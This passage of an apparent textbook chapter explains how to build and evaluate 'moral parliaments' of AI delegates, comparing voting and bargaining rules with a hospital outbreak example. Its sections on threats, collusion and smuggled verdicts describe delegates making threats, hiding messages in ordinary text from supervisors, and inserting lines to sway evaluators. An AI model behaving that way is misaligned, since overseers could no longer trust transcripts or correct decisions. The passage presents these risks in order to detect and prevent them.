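| Kantian deontologist | not present | Keep |
| Legal specialist | not present | Lottery |

The lottery won 4–2 both times, but three of the four permanent members voted differently on the second panel. The legal specialist argued that taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another might break the law. The consequentialist then considered lawsuits, distress among staff and lost public trust, and changed sides.

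This suggests that a new delegate in a parliament can influence the other delegates as well as cast its own votes. In the outbreak case, a delegate that knew privacy law might change the utilitarian's score for the named records even if the seats stayed the same. However, the comparison used one debate per panel, and some personas might have voted differently if the same panel had met again.

The debates also show that a secret ballot isn't enough, because personas can still base their votes on false evidence. Some cited studies that don't exist or got figures wrong. The Uehiro Oxford Institute suggests connecting the personas to live databases or web search. It also proposes letting them amend proposals, bargain and write new policies. They could do none of these in the ADEPT debates, which therefore tested deliberation among AI personas but not negotiation.

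### Comparing arguments without a conversation

In the Jiminy advisor, each member represents a stakeholder, such as a manufacturer or a government, and supplies a list of rules in advance. A program turns the rules into arguments and works out which arguments survive attacks from the others, so the members don't need to talk to each other.

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, work through the case of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. Its program considers five arguments:

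- A, from the parents: the home should tell them about bad behaviour and then leave the police out of it.
- B, from the law: smoking marijuana is illegal, so the home should alert the police.
- C, from the manufacturer: the home should protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires otherwise.
- D, from the child: the smoking isn't illegal if it is for a medical purpose.
- E, from the home's sensors: the smoking is recreational.

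An argument survives if nothing attacks it or if every argument that attacks it fails. Nothing attacks E, so E survives and defeats D. That leaves B in conflict with A and C, and two sets of arguments are consistent: B with E, or A and C with E. The program has to use a ranking of values to choose between them. The example ranks legality first, and under one way of comparing the sets, the home calls the police. Under another, the two sets tie.

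Argument has settled the factual dispute about why the teenager was smoking, but not the moral dispute about whether to involve the police. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) add an intermediate step for dilemmas that the arguments alone don't settle. The program combines the stakeholders' rules, which may produce arguments that no single stakeholder could have made. If this fails, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the situation. Liao and colleagues reject majority voting, so a parliament would replace that last step with its own vote.

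Their design also includes a way for the system to notice a moral decision, which the textbook's outline of an AI parliament lacks. Each stakeholder lists in advance the situations it considers sensitive, and the agent consults the advisor only when one of them comes up. The system can therefore miss a sensitive situation that nobody predicted.

An argument graph is useful in a parliament mainly because it counts each argument once, even if a delegate makes it ten times. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) adds that an argument graph may make decisions easier to explain to people, since anyone can trace which argument defeated which.

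Language models could write the arguments, and an ordinary program could maintain the graph. In the outbreak case, the utilitarian argues for releasing the names because tracing prevents infections, and the deontologist replies that the patients haven't consented. If someone then adds that a third of the patients signed a research form, that defeats the deontologist's objection only for those patients, and the graph would show that the delegates still disagree about the other two thirds. But a model would still have to decide whether one argument attacks another, and it could get that wrong.

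### When models discuss moral questions in groups

Two experiments have directly tested how ordinary discussion affects language models' moral judgements, which none of these three designs shows. Both found that discussion changes the judgements in a consistent direction.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared models that judged dilemmas alone with models that discussed them in pairs or threes. The six models included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, and each group consisted of copies of the same model. The copies discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement. They rated how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 7, then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

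The groups were more willing than models working alone to accept harm in dilemmas where the agent must harm someone directly, such as by pushing one person to their death to save five. The published estimate implies that the groups' odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high. All six models showed the effect, although for GPT-4.1 it was statistically significant only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas where the harm was less direct, such as those that involve flipping a switch.

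Human groups shift in a similar way, apparently because discussion makes people focus more on consequences. It is less clear why the models shifted. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that some became more impartial between people and others became less sensitive to moral rules. Taken at face value, their estimates for individual models support only the second explanation. Willingness to cause harm for a greater good rose in five of the six models, while impartiality fell significantly in three and rose significantly in none.

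If the same thing happened in a parliament, discussion would give utilitarianism more influence than its seats do. Suppose the deontological delegate scores the named records at 0 before the talks and 0.5 after them. It would now prefer them to the ward counts, and the hospital would release the names even though no argument about the patients' consent had changed. But Keshmirian and colleagues' models had no assigned theory to defend, and a good brief might prevent much of this drift.

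In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues put five different models in the same group: Grok 4 Fast, GPT-4.1 mini, and versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. The models considered 1,000 dilemmas based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They first voted privately. If they disagreed, they saw one another's votes and reasons, then debated for up to five rounds.

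The models ended up unanimous in 947 of the 1,000 dilemmas, but debate moved their decisions further from people's. Todorov and colleagues measured how strongly the choices depended on features such as age, species and number of lives, and compared this with the human data. The average gap, where 0 is a perfect match, grew from 0.209 in the private votes to 0.315 after debate. The models had turned moderate preferences into nearly absolute rules, such as always saving humans over animals. The gap did shrink for age and gender, two of the features on which the models had disagreed most.

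Builders should worry more about how the models reached agreement than about the new decisions themselves. Todorov and colleagues don't claim that the decisions were morally worse, and a parliament isn't supposed to copy public opinion anyway. But the odds that a model would change its vote were about 27 times as high if it started in the minority. Some of this is to be expected, since a model in the majority receives fewer objections. But the Qwen model started closest to human preferences, changed its vote in 34% of dilemmas, and ended about as far from those preferences as the others. Grok changed its vote in only 10%. A model that rarely changes its vote could therefore gain influence for its theory that has nothing to do with credence, which is another reason to build every delegate on the same model.

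Both experiments encouraged consensus, which a parliament doesn't need because it can vote. ADEPT's personas had fixed roles and a secret ballot, and they were still divided after their debates. This isn't a controlled comparison, but it is probably safest to tell delegates that their job is to represent a theory and find acceptable deals, and that they may still disagree at the end.

*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) examines how agreement comes about by having models play the twelve jurors from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone dissenter gradually wins over the rest. It reports that a model's flexibility, not its general capability, determined how closely the discussion resembled human persuasion. A builder therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be better at responding to arguments.

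*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines how groups of models lose facts and converge on one position as they talk. In one of its transcripts, agents discuss whether a woman should have reminded her boyfriend again about something that mattered for a trip. By the third round, one agent says its view is "shifting just a bit closer to the majority view". It also says that she had already reminded him many times, so a reader can't tell whether that reason or the majority changed its view.

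*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses two methods that could help separate these causes. In the first, researchers put a model in a discussion with three others that argue for positions the researchers can set. In the second, they tell a model what it supposedly answered before, then ask the question again. A builder could use the first method to test whether the deontological delegate gives way to three weak arguments as easily as to one good one, and the second to test whether it will defend a score it never gave.

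*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) brings the research closer to a real negotiation between moral views. Two agents negotiate over hospital triage for three rounds, and one draws on documents that explain a particular ethical framework. Chaki and colleagues treat fairness as emerging from the exchange, which is a good reason to test delegates together as well as individually.

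### Threats

Delegates that can bargain can also make threats. Suppose the utilitarian delegate proposes a fourth option, to post the patients' names on a public website. It scores this at 0.9, only slightly below giving the names to the researchers. The deontologist considers it far worse than anything on the original list and scores it at, say, −2, on the scale where the named records score 0. The utilitarian threatens to vote for the website unless the deontologist accepts option A.

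Before the threat, the lottery was worth 0.4 to the deontologist, so it had no reason to accept option A. Now the lottery is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.8, so accepting option A, which is worth a certain 0, looks better. The utilitarian lost nothing by making the threat and would have lost very little by carrying it out. The deontologist has lost its bargaining power even though the seats haven't changed.

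Scores that can't go below 0 would make this threat fail, but only by preventing the deontologist from expressing how bad the website is. A better remedy is to have each delegate score the original options before negotiations start. If there is no deal, each delegate's votes go to the option it scored highest, so the utilitarian can't threaten to vote for the website. If new facts emerge during the talks, the delegates can score the original options again, but no one can add a new option to the fallback vote.

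Another approach is to use simpler delegates that can't devise threats. But they would also be worse at devising compromises, and that ability is much of the reason for using capable AI models.

In a transcript, a threat appears as a conditional promise to do something that is a loss by the speaker's own theory. The utilitarian is making a threat when it says "Accept the names or we vote for the website", because it prefers option A to the website. "Accept the ward counts or we vote for the names" is ordinary bargaining, since the utilitarian would vote for the names anyway. A program can check for threats by comparing each promised vote with the speaker's recorded scores.

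### Persuasion without good reasons

A delegate can change its position when it learns a fact that changes what its theory recommends, as ADEPT's consequentialist did when it considered lawsuits. It can also accept a deal. But it shouldn't come to believe that its theory is wrong, because the credences already account for that possibility, and a deontologist that became a utilitarian during the debate would in effect give its seats to utilitarianism.

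Longer arguments may be more persuasive simply because they are longer. In Todorov and colleagues' experiment, each additional 100 words of argument was associated with about five times the odds of a changed vote. This is only a correlation, and harder dilemmas may produce both longer arguments and more changes of mind. Still, a delegate that learned to win by writing more would be hard to distinguish from one with better reasons.

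Word limits and an argument graph both help. After the talks, a builder can also test for undue influence by giving a fresh copy of each delegate the facts that came up, but none of the speeches, and asking it to score the options again. If the deontological delegate finished the debate with 0.5 for the named records and the fresh copy gives them 0, the delegate was probably swayed by the speeches rather than the facts. The parliament should then use the fresh copy's score.

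Two warning signs in a transcript are a delegate changing its score when no new fact or argument has appeared, and a delegate citing how many others disagree with it as a reason to change its mind. The builder can require delegates to give the fact or argument behind each change of score, and have a separate model check that it is new. The builder also needs to check separately that any cited studies exist, since a fresh copy of the delegate would accept invented ones too.

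### Collusion

Delegates are supposed to form coalitions. An alliance becomes collusion when delegates hide it from the people who supervise them, or when they work together for something that none of their theories supports. Delegates built on the same model might do the latter without planning to, by settling on whatever that model would have recommended if it had no brief.

Keshmirian and colleagues list collusion and covert coordination among the risks of multi-agent systems, and point out that testing each agent alone won't reveal them. They cite earlier research on agents that hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Nobody has shown that the delegates in a moral parliament would do this. If they did, it would undermine one of the main arguments for using a parliament, which is that people can read the transcript to see how the system reached its decision.

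The first step is to give the delegates no private channel. A separate model can also paraphrase each message before passing it on, which should destroy most hidden codes but might lose a subtle point.

Hidden agreements may still show up in the votes. If the deontological delegate votes for the named records, which it scores at 0, the transcript should contain a concession that explains why. A vote that goes against a delegate's scores with no recorded concession is worth investigating. So is a coalition that keeps appearing in unrelated cases, particularly if it agrees with the answer the base model gives without the parliament.

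### Smuggled verdicts and contradictory compromises

Editing creates two problems that speeches don't. The first is that a delegate can delete another delegate's work and start again. Ouwerx and colleagues considered preventing this by allowing delegates only to add text to the end of a draft. The second is that a delegate can reverse a draft's recommendation without deleting anything. If the utilitarian writes that the hospital should release the names, the deontologist can add that this would be wrong and that the hospital should withhold everything instead.

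An edit might also add a sentence meant to influence the evaluators, such as a claim that the answer satisfies every moral theory, and a language model might score the draft higher because of it. To prevent this, a separate model should reduce each draft to the action it recommends and the facts it relies on, and the evaluators should score only that summary. Comparing the summaries from before and after each edit would also reveal a reversed recommendation that the full text conceals.

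Ouwerx and colleagues recommend allowing any kind of edit and handling wholesale replacement case by case, with technical fixes they don't specify. One simple fix is to include the unedited drafts in the final scoring. A delegate then gains nothing by deleting a rival's answer, because the original can still win.

Additions can also make an answer contradict itself. If a draft says to sacrifice one person to save five, a deontologist whose theory forbids killing can't fix it by adding a sentence. The deontologist might instead add that compassion for the larger number is a virtue, which would score well with the other evaluators but depart from its own theory. The threshold in the modifier's reward should discourage this, if the modifier's own evaluator detects it.

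Some contradictions are harder to see. In the desert-island example, the virtue ethicist's draft ends up giving everyone some food, putting those in need first, and using the remainder to reward productive work. Each delegate gets a clause they like, but the group has little food. If nothing is left over, the utilitarian's clause about rewards has no effect. If the group sets food aside for rewards first, people in need may go hungry. The delegates have agreed on a text that leaves this conflict for whoever hands out the food to settle.

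The hospital's version would be "release the names while respecting every patient's consent". A compromise like this looks successful in a transcript because all the scores are high. The warning sign is that each delegate praises a different part of it. Before scoring, the builder can have two copies of a separate model each turn the draft into an instruction that says which records go to whom. If one copy sends the names and the other sends nothing, the builder returns the draft to the delegates.

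## Turning the deliberation into a decision

When the talks end, the parliament needs a rule that turns the delegates' positions into one choice. In the outbreak case, different rules give different answers even if no delegate's view changes. The utilitarian delegates score option A (the named records) at 1, option B (nothing without consent) at 0 and option C (the ward counts) at 0.65. The deontologists score A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.45.

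If every delegate votes for the option its theory ranks first and the option with the most votes wins, A wins by 60 to 40. A also wins under MEC, with a total of 0.60 against 0.40 for B and 0.57 for C (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.45).

Proportional chances voting gives the delegates a reason to vote for C. If each side votes for its favorite option, A has a 60% chance of winning and B has a 40% chance. That lottery is worth 0.60 to the utilitarians and 0.40 to the deontologists. If they all vote for C, it is certain to win. That is worth 0.65 to the utilitarians and 0.45 to the deontologists, so each side gains 0.05.

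The lottery works badly if the delegates don't bargain first. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* gives an example in which three actions score 0, 99 and 100 under one theory and 100, 99 and 0 under another. If each delegate votes for the action that scores highest under their theory, the lottery never picks the second action, although it is nearly the best under both.

### Why a deal has to bind

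Suppose both sides promise to vote for C and then cast secret ballots. The table shows what each result is worth to each side, with the utilitarians' value first.

| | Deontologists vote for C | Deontologists vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians vote for C | 0.65, 0.45 | 0.39, 0.67 |
| Utilitarians vote for A | 0.86, 0.18 | 0.60, 0.40 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by breaking the deal whatever the other does. The utilitarians gain 0.21 by voting for A, and the deontologists gain 0.22 by voting for B. But if both break the deal, they end up with the lottery it was meant to replace, and both do worse than if they had kept it.

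Newberry and Ord let delegates make deals but give no way to enforce them. Software can easily enforce a deal. Once both sides have signed the deal, a program casts all 100 votes for C. If either side refuses, every delegate votes as it likes.

Trades across several issues need the same protection, because one side often has to keep its part of the deal first. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. Her credence is split equally between utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. The utilitarian delegates care mostly about where the money goes, and the common-sense delegates about not killing.

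| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Money to prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Money to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The first number in each cell is the utilitarian score. If Jenny settles each question with a separate fair lottery, each theory's expected score is 0. If each side gives way on the question where it has less at stake, each theory scores 9.

Suppose the parliament votes on the killing first. The utilitarians keep their promise and vote against it. When the vote on the money comes, the common-sense delegates can gain half a point in expectation by breaking their own promise, and the utilitarians would lose 9.5. A program therefore has to record the whole trade before the first vote and cast the later votes itself.

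### A lottery that never takes place

If a parliament holds enough real lotteries, even a dangerous theory with very few seats will eventually win one. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of a "doomsday button" that shuts down the internet forever. The agent could instead draw once, before deployment, to choose a policy for all its future decisions. But there would still be many draws, because many teams would deploy agents, each with its own draw, and every change in the credences would require a new one.

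Newberry and Ord avoid this by keeping Bostrom's trick, in which the delegates expect a lottery but the option with the most votes always wins. With a binding deal, C gets all 100 votes. They accept that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but say that in an imaginary one we can stipulate that the delegates don't know.

A builder can't be sure that AI delegates will believe a lottery decides the outcome when the option with the most votes actually always wins. Bostrom published this trick in 2009, so a general-purpose model may well have read about it. A delegate that remembers earlier votes could also work it out, because a side with 60% of the votes would win ten real lotteries in a row only about 0.6% of the time. Starting each session with fresh copies removes those memories, but not what the model learned in training.

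The trick can fail even if the utilitarians only suspect it. Let *q* be the probability they give to the lottery being fake. If it is fake, refusing the deal gets them A for certain, and if it is real, refusing is worth 0.6. The value of refusing is therefore

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4q

This is more than the 0.65 they get from C whenever *q* is above 0.125, so a suspicion of just over one in eight is enough to end the deal. The builder could ask delegates whether they believe in the lottery, but the question might make them suspicious.

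The deception also conflicts with keeping logs for people to inspect, because anyone who read them would find that the system misleads its delegates about the rules. A more honest version would hold the lottery if talks fail, after removing any catastrophic options. A lottery might be tolerable for dividing a budget, but a hospital would struggle to explain to a patient that it released her records because of a random number.

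### When the last step adds up the scores

Ouwerx and colleagues also want their delegates to expect a lottery, but their system applies MEC to the finished drafts. In the outbreak case, a draft recommending A would narrowly beat one recommending C. This last step could therefore discard a good compromise that the delegates had negotiated.

A compromise is more likely to lose if the builder keeps the unedited drafts in the final scoring to protect against delegates that delete their rivals' work, because the utilitarian's original draft would still be there and would win. A builder who wants that protection and also wants compromises to win needs a different final rule.

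Adding up scores, which voting theorists call range voting, also rewards exaggeration. If the deontologists report 0.55 for C instead of 0.45, C's total rises to 0.61 and it wins. The utilitarians could then report 0 for C, and A would win again. To prevent this, separate evaluators should produce the scores, and the models that negotiate shouldn't be able to change them.

### Choosing the exchange rate

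MEC's totals depend on treating the two theories' scales as equal. If we multiply all the deontological scores by an exchange rate *m*, the totals become 0.6 for A, 0.4*m* for B and 0.39 + 0.18*m* for C.

| Exchange rate | MEC picks |
|---|---|
| Below 1.17 | A: named records |
| Between 1.17 and 1.77 | C: counts by ward |
| Above 1.77 | B: nothing without consent |

A builder could get any of the three answers by choosing the exchange rate, even with fixed credences and no ambiguity in either theory's preferences.

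The verdict is just as fragile in the textbook's example of Alex, who can save his friend by lying to a murderer. A 5% change in the deontologists' score would reverse it, and nobody can compare the badness of a lie with the badness of a death that precisely.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* uses an agent in a small simulated world to demonstrate the problem. A runaway trolley is heading for several people, and the agent can divert it towards one person instead. Under deontology, doing nothing scores 0, while diverting the trolley scores −1 in one version and −10 in another. The two versions express the same preferences in different units, but under MEC the agent behaved very differently in each.

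For theories that only rank the options, the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. In the outbreak case, A gets 2 points from the utilitarians and 0 from the deontologists, for a weighted total of 1.2. C gets 1.0 and B gets 0.8. The Borda count needs no exchange rate, but it ignores how strongly a theory prefers one option to another. C would get the same total even if both theories considered it almost perfect.

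### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Fanaticism is the most extreme form of this problem. If Alex also had a credence of one in a thousand in a theory that scores any lie at −1,000,000, its weighted score of −1,000 would outweigh the total of +10 from his other three theories. Theories on which most options can't be compared cause a different problem. Newberry and Ord note that, on one reading, even a tiny credence in such a theory leaves MEC with no answer.

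*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance they are still inside. The utilitarian theory favours the left room because the expected number of people saved there is two. Under the deontological theory, saving a person in plain view is close to an absolute duty.

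| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | MEC total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

MEC sends the robot to the right, so a theory with a credence of 0.01 has made the decision.

Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. The first is a trimmed mean. For each option, the program sorts the theories' scores, removes the most extreme theories at each end up to a share *k* of the total credence, and averages the rest. Setting *k* to 0.1 removes deontology, and the robot goes left. The second replacement picks the option with the highest median score, where the median is the score with at most half the credence above it and at most half below. The medians are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left again.

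Under MEC, a theory can provably determine the decision however small its credence, as long as it assigns high enough stakes. The trimmed mean prevents this for theories whose combined credence is at most *k*, and the median prevents it for theories whose combined credence is less than half.

The median achieves this by ignoring minority views. In the outbreak case, utilitarianism has more than half the credence, so every option's median is its utilitarian score and A wins. Like My Favourite Option, the median can choose an act that is an atrocity according to theories with nearly half the credence. Szabo and colleagues think a moderate amount of trimming is probably the best compromise. In the hospital case, however, setting *k* at 0.1 gives the same result as MEC, because neither theory has little enough credence to be removed.

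The trimmed mean has another flaw. Because it removes only whole theories, splitting a theory can change the result. If *k* is 0.1, a theory with a credence of 0.2 can't be removed, but if the builder splits it into two identical versions of 0.1 each, the program can remove one of them. Removing exactly a tenth of the credence from each end, even if this takes only part of a theory, fixes the flaw. Neither replacement supplies an exchange rate, however, because both assume that the theories already share a scale.

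### Giving each theory a budget of votes

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* proposes two rules that don't need a shared scale. In the first, Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions over a series of decisions. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest total of

credence × votes

The rule is named after the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. The experiments used reinforcement learning to train a strategy for spending each theory's votes.

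When the agent faced only one trolley decision, both theories cast all their votes for the action they ranked highest, so the theory with more credence won no matter how many people were on the track. When the agent faced two decisions in a row and didn't know how serious the second would be, the theories learned to save votes for it if the first was minor.

Nash voting also failed to find a compromise in another version of the problem, where the agent could do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or push a large man in front of it.

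| | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −(number of people on the track) |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

With ten people on the track, diverting the trolley is nearly as good as pushing the man for the utilitarians, and it avoids what the deontologists consider the worst act. But apart from a few stray results, Nash voting chose it only when the theories had trained against a changing opponent and so couldn't predict exactly how the other side would vote, and even then only occasionally.

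The result can also depend on how the builder applies the credences. Suppose casting n votes uses n² units of budget, so two votes use four units. If the builder gives utilitarianism a budget of 0.6 and deontology 0.4, they can cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes, and utilitarianism wins. If the builder splits deontology into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, the two can together cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes and win. The builder can avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and then multiplying its votes by its credence.

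The paper's other rule, variance voting, prevents theories from voting strategically. A program takes each theory's honest scores and rescales them so that all theories have the same spread:

vote = credence × (score − the theory's average score) / the theory's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. If a theory multiplies all its scores by ten, its standard deviation grows tenfold, so its votes stay the same. In the experiments, variance voting gave the same result whether deontology scored diverting the trolley at −1 or −10. It also chose the compromise when the two credences were similar. In the outbreak case, if we measure the spread across only the three options, A gets 0.18, C 0.11 and B −0.29, so the hospital releases the names.

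The weakness of variance voting is that an option that no theory would choose can change the winner. One experiment included an action that would harm a great many people, which utilitarianism scored at −300 and deontology at −10. In many cases, adding this action made the agent do nothing instead of diverting the trolley. The −300 score stretched the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between the other two actions barely counted.

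The same thing can happen in the hospital. Suppose someone adds the option of deleting every patient's records, which the utilitarians score at −3 and the deontologists at 0. The totals become 0.75 for B, 0.46 for C and 0.16 for A, so the hospital withholds everything. The builder can prevent this by first removing any option that is worse than another according to at least one theory and better according to none. Deleting the records is worse than A for the utilitarians and no better for the deontologists, so the builder removes it. According to the paper, it isn't obvious how to extend this fix to more complicated cases.

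A perfect voting rule may not exist. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no fixed rule for combining rankings can always meet two reasonable conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator. The first is that the rule never picks an option if there is another that every voter prefers. The second is that adding a losing option never changes the winner. Variance voting meets the first condition and breaks the second. The paper includes an unproved conjecture that Nash voting does the reverse.

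The builder also has to choose which situations to measure the spread over. If there are only two options and the program rescales each decision separately, every theory gives +1 to its favourite and −1 to the other before weighting. The theory with the higher credence then always wins, whatever the stakes. The experiments avoided this by averaging over all the situations the agent might face. A hospital could do the same by measuring the spread once on a large set of typical requests and using that value for every decision.

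All of these results come from tiny simulated worlds with scores that the researchers chose. Each version had only one training run, and Nash voting was often unstable. The results are good evidence about how the rules behave, but they don't show how well language-model delegates would do under those rules.

### Calculating the bargain

A program can also work out what the delegates ought to agree on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do this with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool in economics and a different idea from Nash voting. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each theory would get if there were no deal. It then chooses the option with the highest product, over all theories, of

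(the option's score − the score at the disagreement point)^credence

Maximising this product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the theories' gains. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so an extra gain counts for more when a theory has gained little. An option that leaves any theory with no gain has a product of 0.

The rule needs no exchange rate between theories' scores, because multiplying one theory's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. Splitting a theory with weight 0.4 into two identical versions with weight 0.2 each also has no effect, because x^0.2 × x^0.2 = x^0.4.

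The result depends heavily on the disagreement point.

| If there is no deal | Disagreement point (utilitarian, deontological) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst score | 0, 0 | C |
| The lottery decides | 0.6, 0.4 | C |
| The hospital sends nothing | 0, 1 | B |

With the first disagreement point, C's product is 0.65^0.6 × 0.45^0.4 ≈ 0.56, and A's and B's products are 0. With the second, C is the only option that improves on the lottery for both theories. If the program can also choose lotteries between options, the best one gives C a 99% chance and A a 1% chance, which is almost the same as choosing C outright.

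The third disagreement point describes what would really happen if the hour ran out. It gives the deontologists a veto, since they already have everything they want and no deal can improve on it. The lottery seems fairest, because it gives each theory a starting position that reflects its credence. It also removes the need for deception, because it is only a number in the formula and nobody has to run it or pretend to.

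Nash bargaining has serious problems of its own, and the first arises in decisions with only two options. Greaves's *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.9 that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 0.1 that it is seriously wrong. With the lottery as the disagreement point, no deal can make both sides better off, so the rule's solution is to eat meat with a probability of 90%, even though most people who took the 10% seriously would choose not to eat it.

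Greaves also points out that the rule breaks down if the person has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. No deal is an improvement according to such a theory, so its gain is always 0, which makes every option's product 0. The builder can leave the theory out, since it gives no reason to prefer one option over another.

A low-credence theory that gives the compromise a low score is harder to deal with. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.01 scores A and B at 1 and C at 0. It scores the lottery above C, and a deal has to score at least as high as the lottery under every theory, so this theory can block C by itself. Giving a veto to a theory with almost no credence is a new kind of fanaticism. Borrowing the idea of trimming would help. The program could allow a deal when the theories that score it below the lottery have a combined credence below some limit, such as 0.1.

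Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a subtler objection about people who want to divide their donations. James is unsure whether to give to a charity that fights poverty or to one that helps animals, because he doesn't know how much animal suffering matters. Many people in his position want to give some money to each. Nash bargaining can recommend a split when MEC recommends giving everything to one charity. But it rates the split no higher than giving all the money to one charity chosen at random, with each charity's chance equal to its share in the split. People who want to split their donations would probably reject that lottery, so the rule seems to reach their answer for the wrong reason.

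Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer at least one version of MEC, though they say the choice isn't clear-cut. In a later version of the paper, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023), they report that bargaining seems somewhat less prone to fanaticism. They also object that the result can depend on whether the parliament takes related decisions together or one at a time, which matters for any system that makes many such decisions.

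Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version in which each theory gets a share of the person's resources proportional to the person's credence in it, then bargains with the others. This suits James, who has a budget to divide, better than it suits the hospital.

### Which compromises people prefer

Philosophers usually defend these rules by appealing to their own intuitions about a few cases. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested the intuitions of American adults instead. Participants chose the "best compromise" from three health policies that would help three groups of equal size by different amounts. In one example, the policies would cut the cost of a medical visit as follows.

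| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Second policy | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Third policy | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding up the benefits, as MEC does, favours the second policy. Multiplying them, as Nash bargaining does, favours the third.

When the product and the sum gave different answers, participants who saw only numbers chose the product's answer 54% of the time and the sum's answer 17% of the time. Participants who also saw charts chose the product's answer 67% to 76% of the time. They preferred it even when the only chart showed each policy's sum as an area, which should have helped the sum. The product also did better than a rule that subtracts points for inequality and a rule that considers only the worst-off group.

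The results with charts are probably more reliable, because people found the numbers hard to use. When both methods recommended the same policy, 42% of the answers given without charts matched it, compared with 64% to 76% of those given with charts.

This is the best evidence here that people like the compromises Nash bargaining picks, but the participants' task was quite different from a moral parliament's. They were dividing benefits between groups of people, and fairness between people is a good reason to avoid leaving anyone with almost nothing, but it is less clear that anyone owes fairness to a theory. Participants were also asked for the best compromise, which may have encouraged them to look for a middle option. They might have answered differently if asked which policy the health department should adopt.

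Moore and colleagues also compared the two methods on existing collections of moral judgements. The methods disagreed in 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine, 1% of cases in a second collection and 15% in a third. The choice of rule may therefore not affect most decisions. But at a rate of 1%, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a year would face 100 disagreements, and those are the cases where a parliament might be worth using.

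### A rule the hospital could use

The hospital could combine the more reliable parts of these rules. The following procedure is a proposal that nobody has tested.

1. A program removes catastrophic options, and then any option that is worse than another for one theory and better for none.
2. Evaluators that the negotiators can't influence score the remaining options, including any that delegates propose during the talks.
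3. The program calculates what the credence lottery would be worth to each theory, without running it.
4. It looks for options that are better than the lottery for every theory, ignoring small theories with a combined credence below 0.1. If there are any, it picks the one with the highest Nash product.
5. If there are none, the delegates vote and the option with the most votes wins.

The delegates can know all of this. The utilitarians would win a straight vote between A and B, so they would prefer that nobody proposed the ward counts. But they can't block the proposal, and the deontologists have good reason to make it, because C raises their score from 0 to 0.45. In a single decision, the program chooses the compromise itself, so no promise needs enforcing. Trades across several decisions would still need a binding record.

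This procedure picks C, while MEC picks A. Before an outbreak begins, the hospital's managers should decide which result they would want in a case like this and set the rule accordingly. If they wait until the researchers' request arrives, whoever chooses the rule will in effect be choosing whether to release the names.

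## Keeping a series of decisions consistent

A hospital's AI agent would convene its parliament many times, and decisions that are sensible individually can still make no sense as a series. Philosophers of moral uncertainty have mostly studied single choices. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* points out that they usually treat an option as a whole possible world. An AI agent instead takes small steps, each of which affects the moral decisions it faces later.

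### Majorities that go round in a circle

Newberry and Ord describe a parliament in which three theories have equal seats and rank three options as follows.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

Theories 1 and 3 rank A above B, theories 1 and 2 rank B above C, and theories 2 and 3 rank C above A. Each theory's own ranking is consistent, but the majority rankings form a cycle. Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, so this parliament's preferences are intransitive. MEC avoids this as long as its exchange rates stay fixed, because it gives each option a single total.

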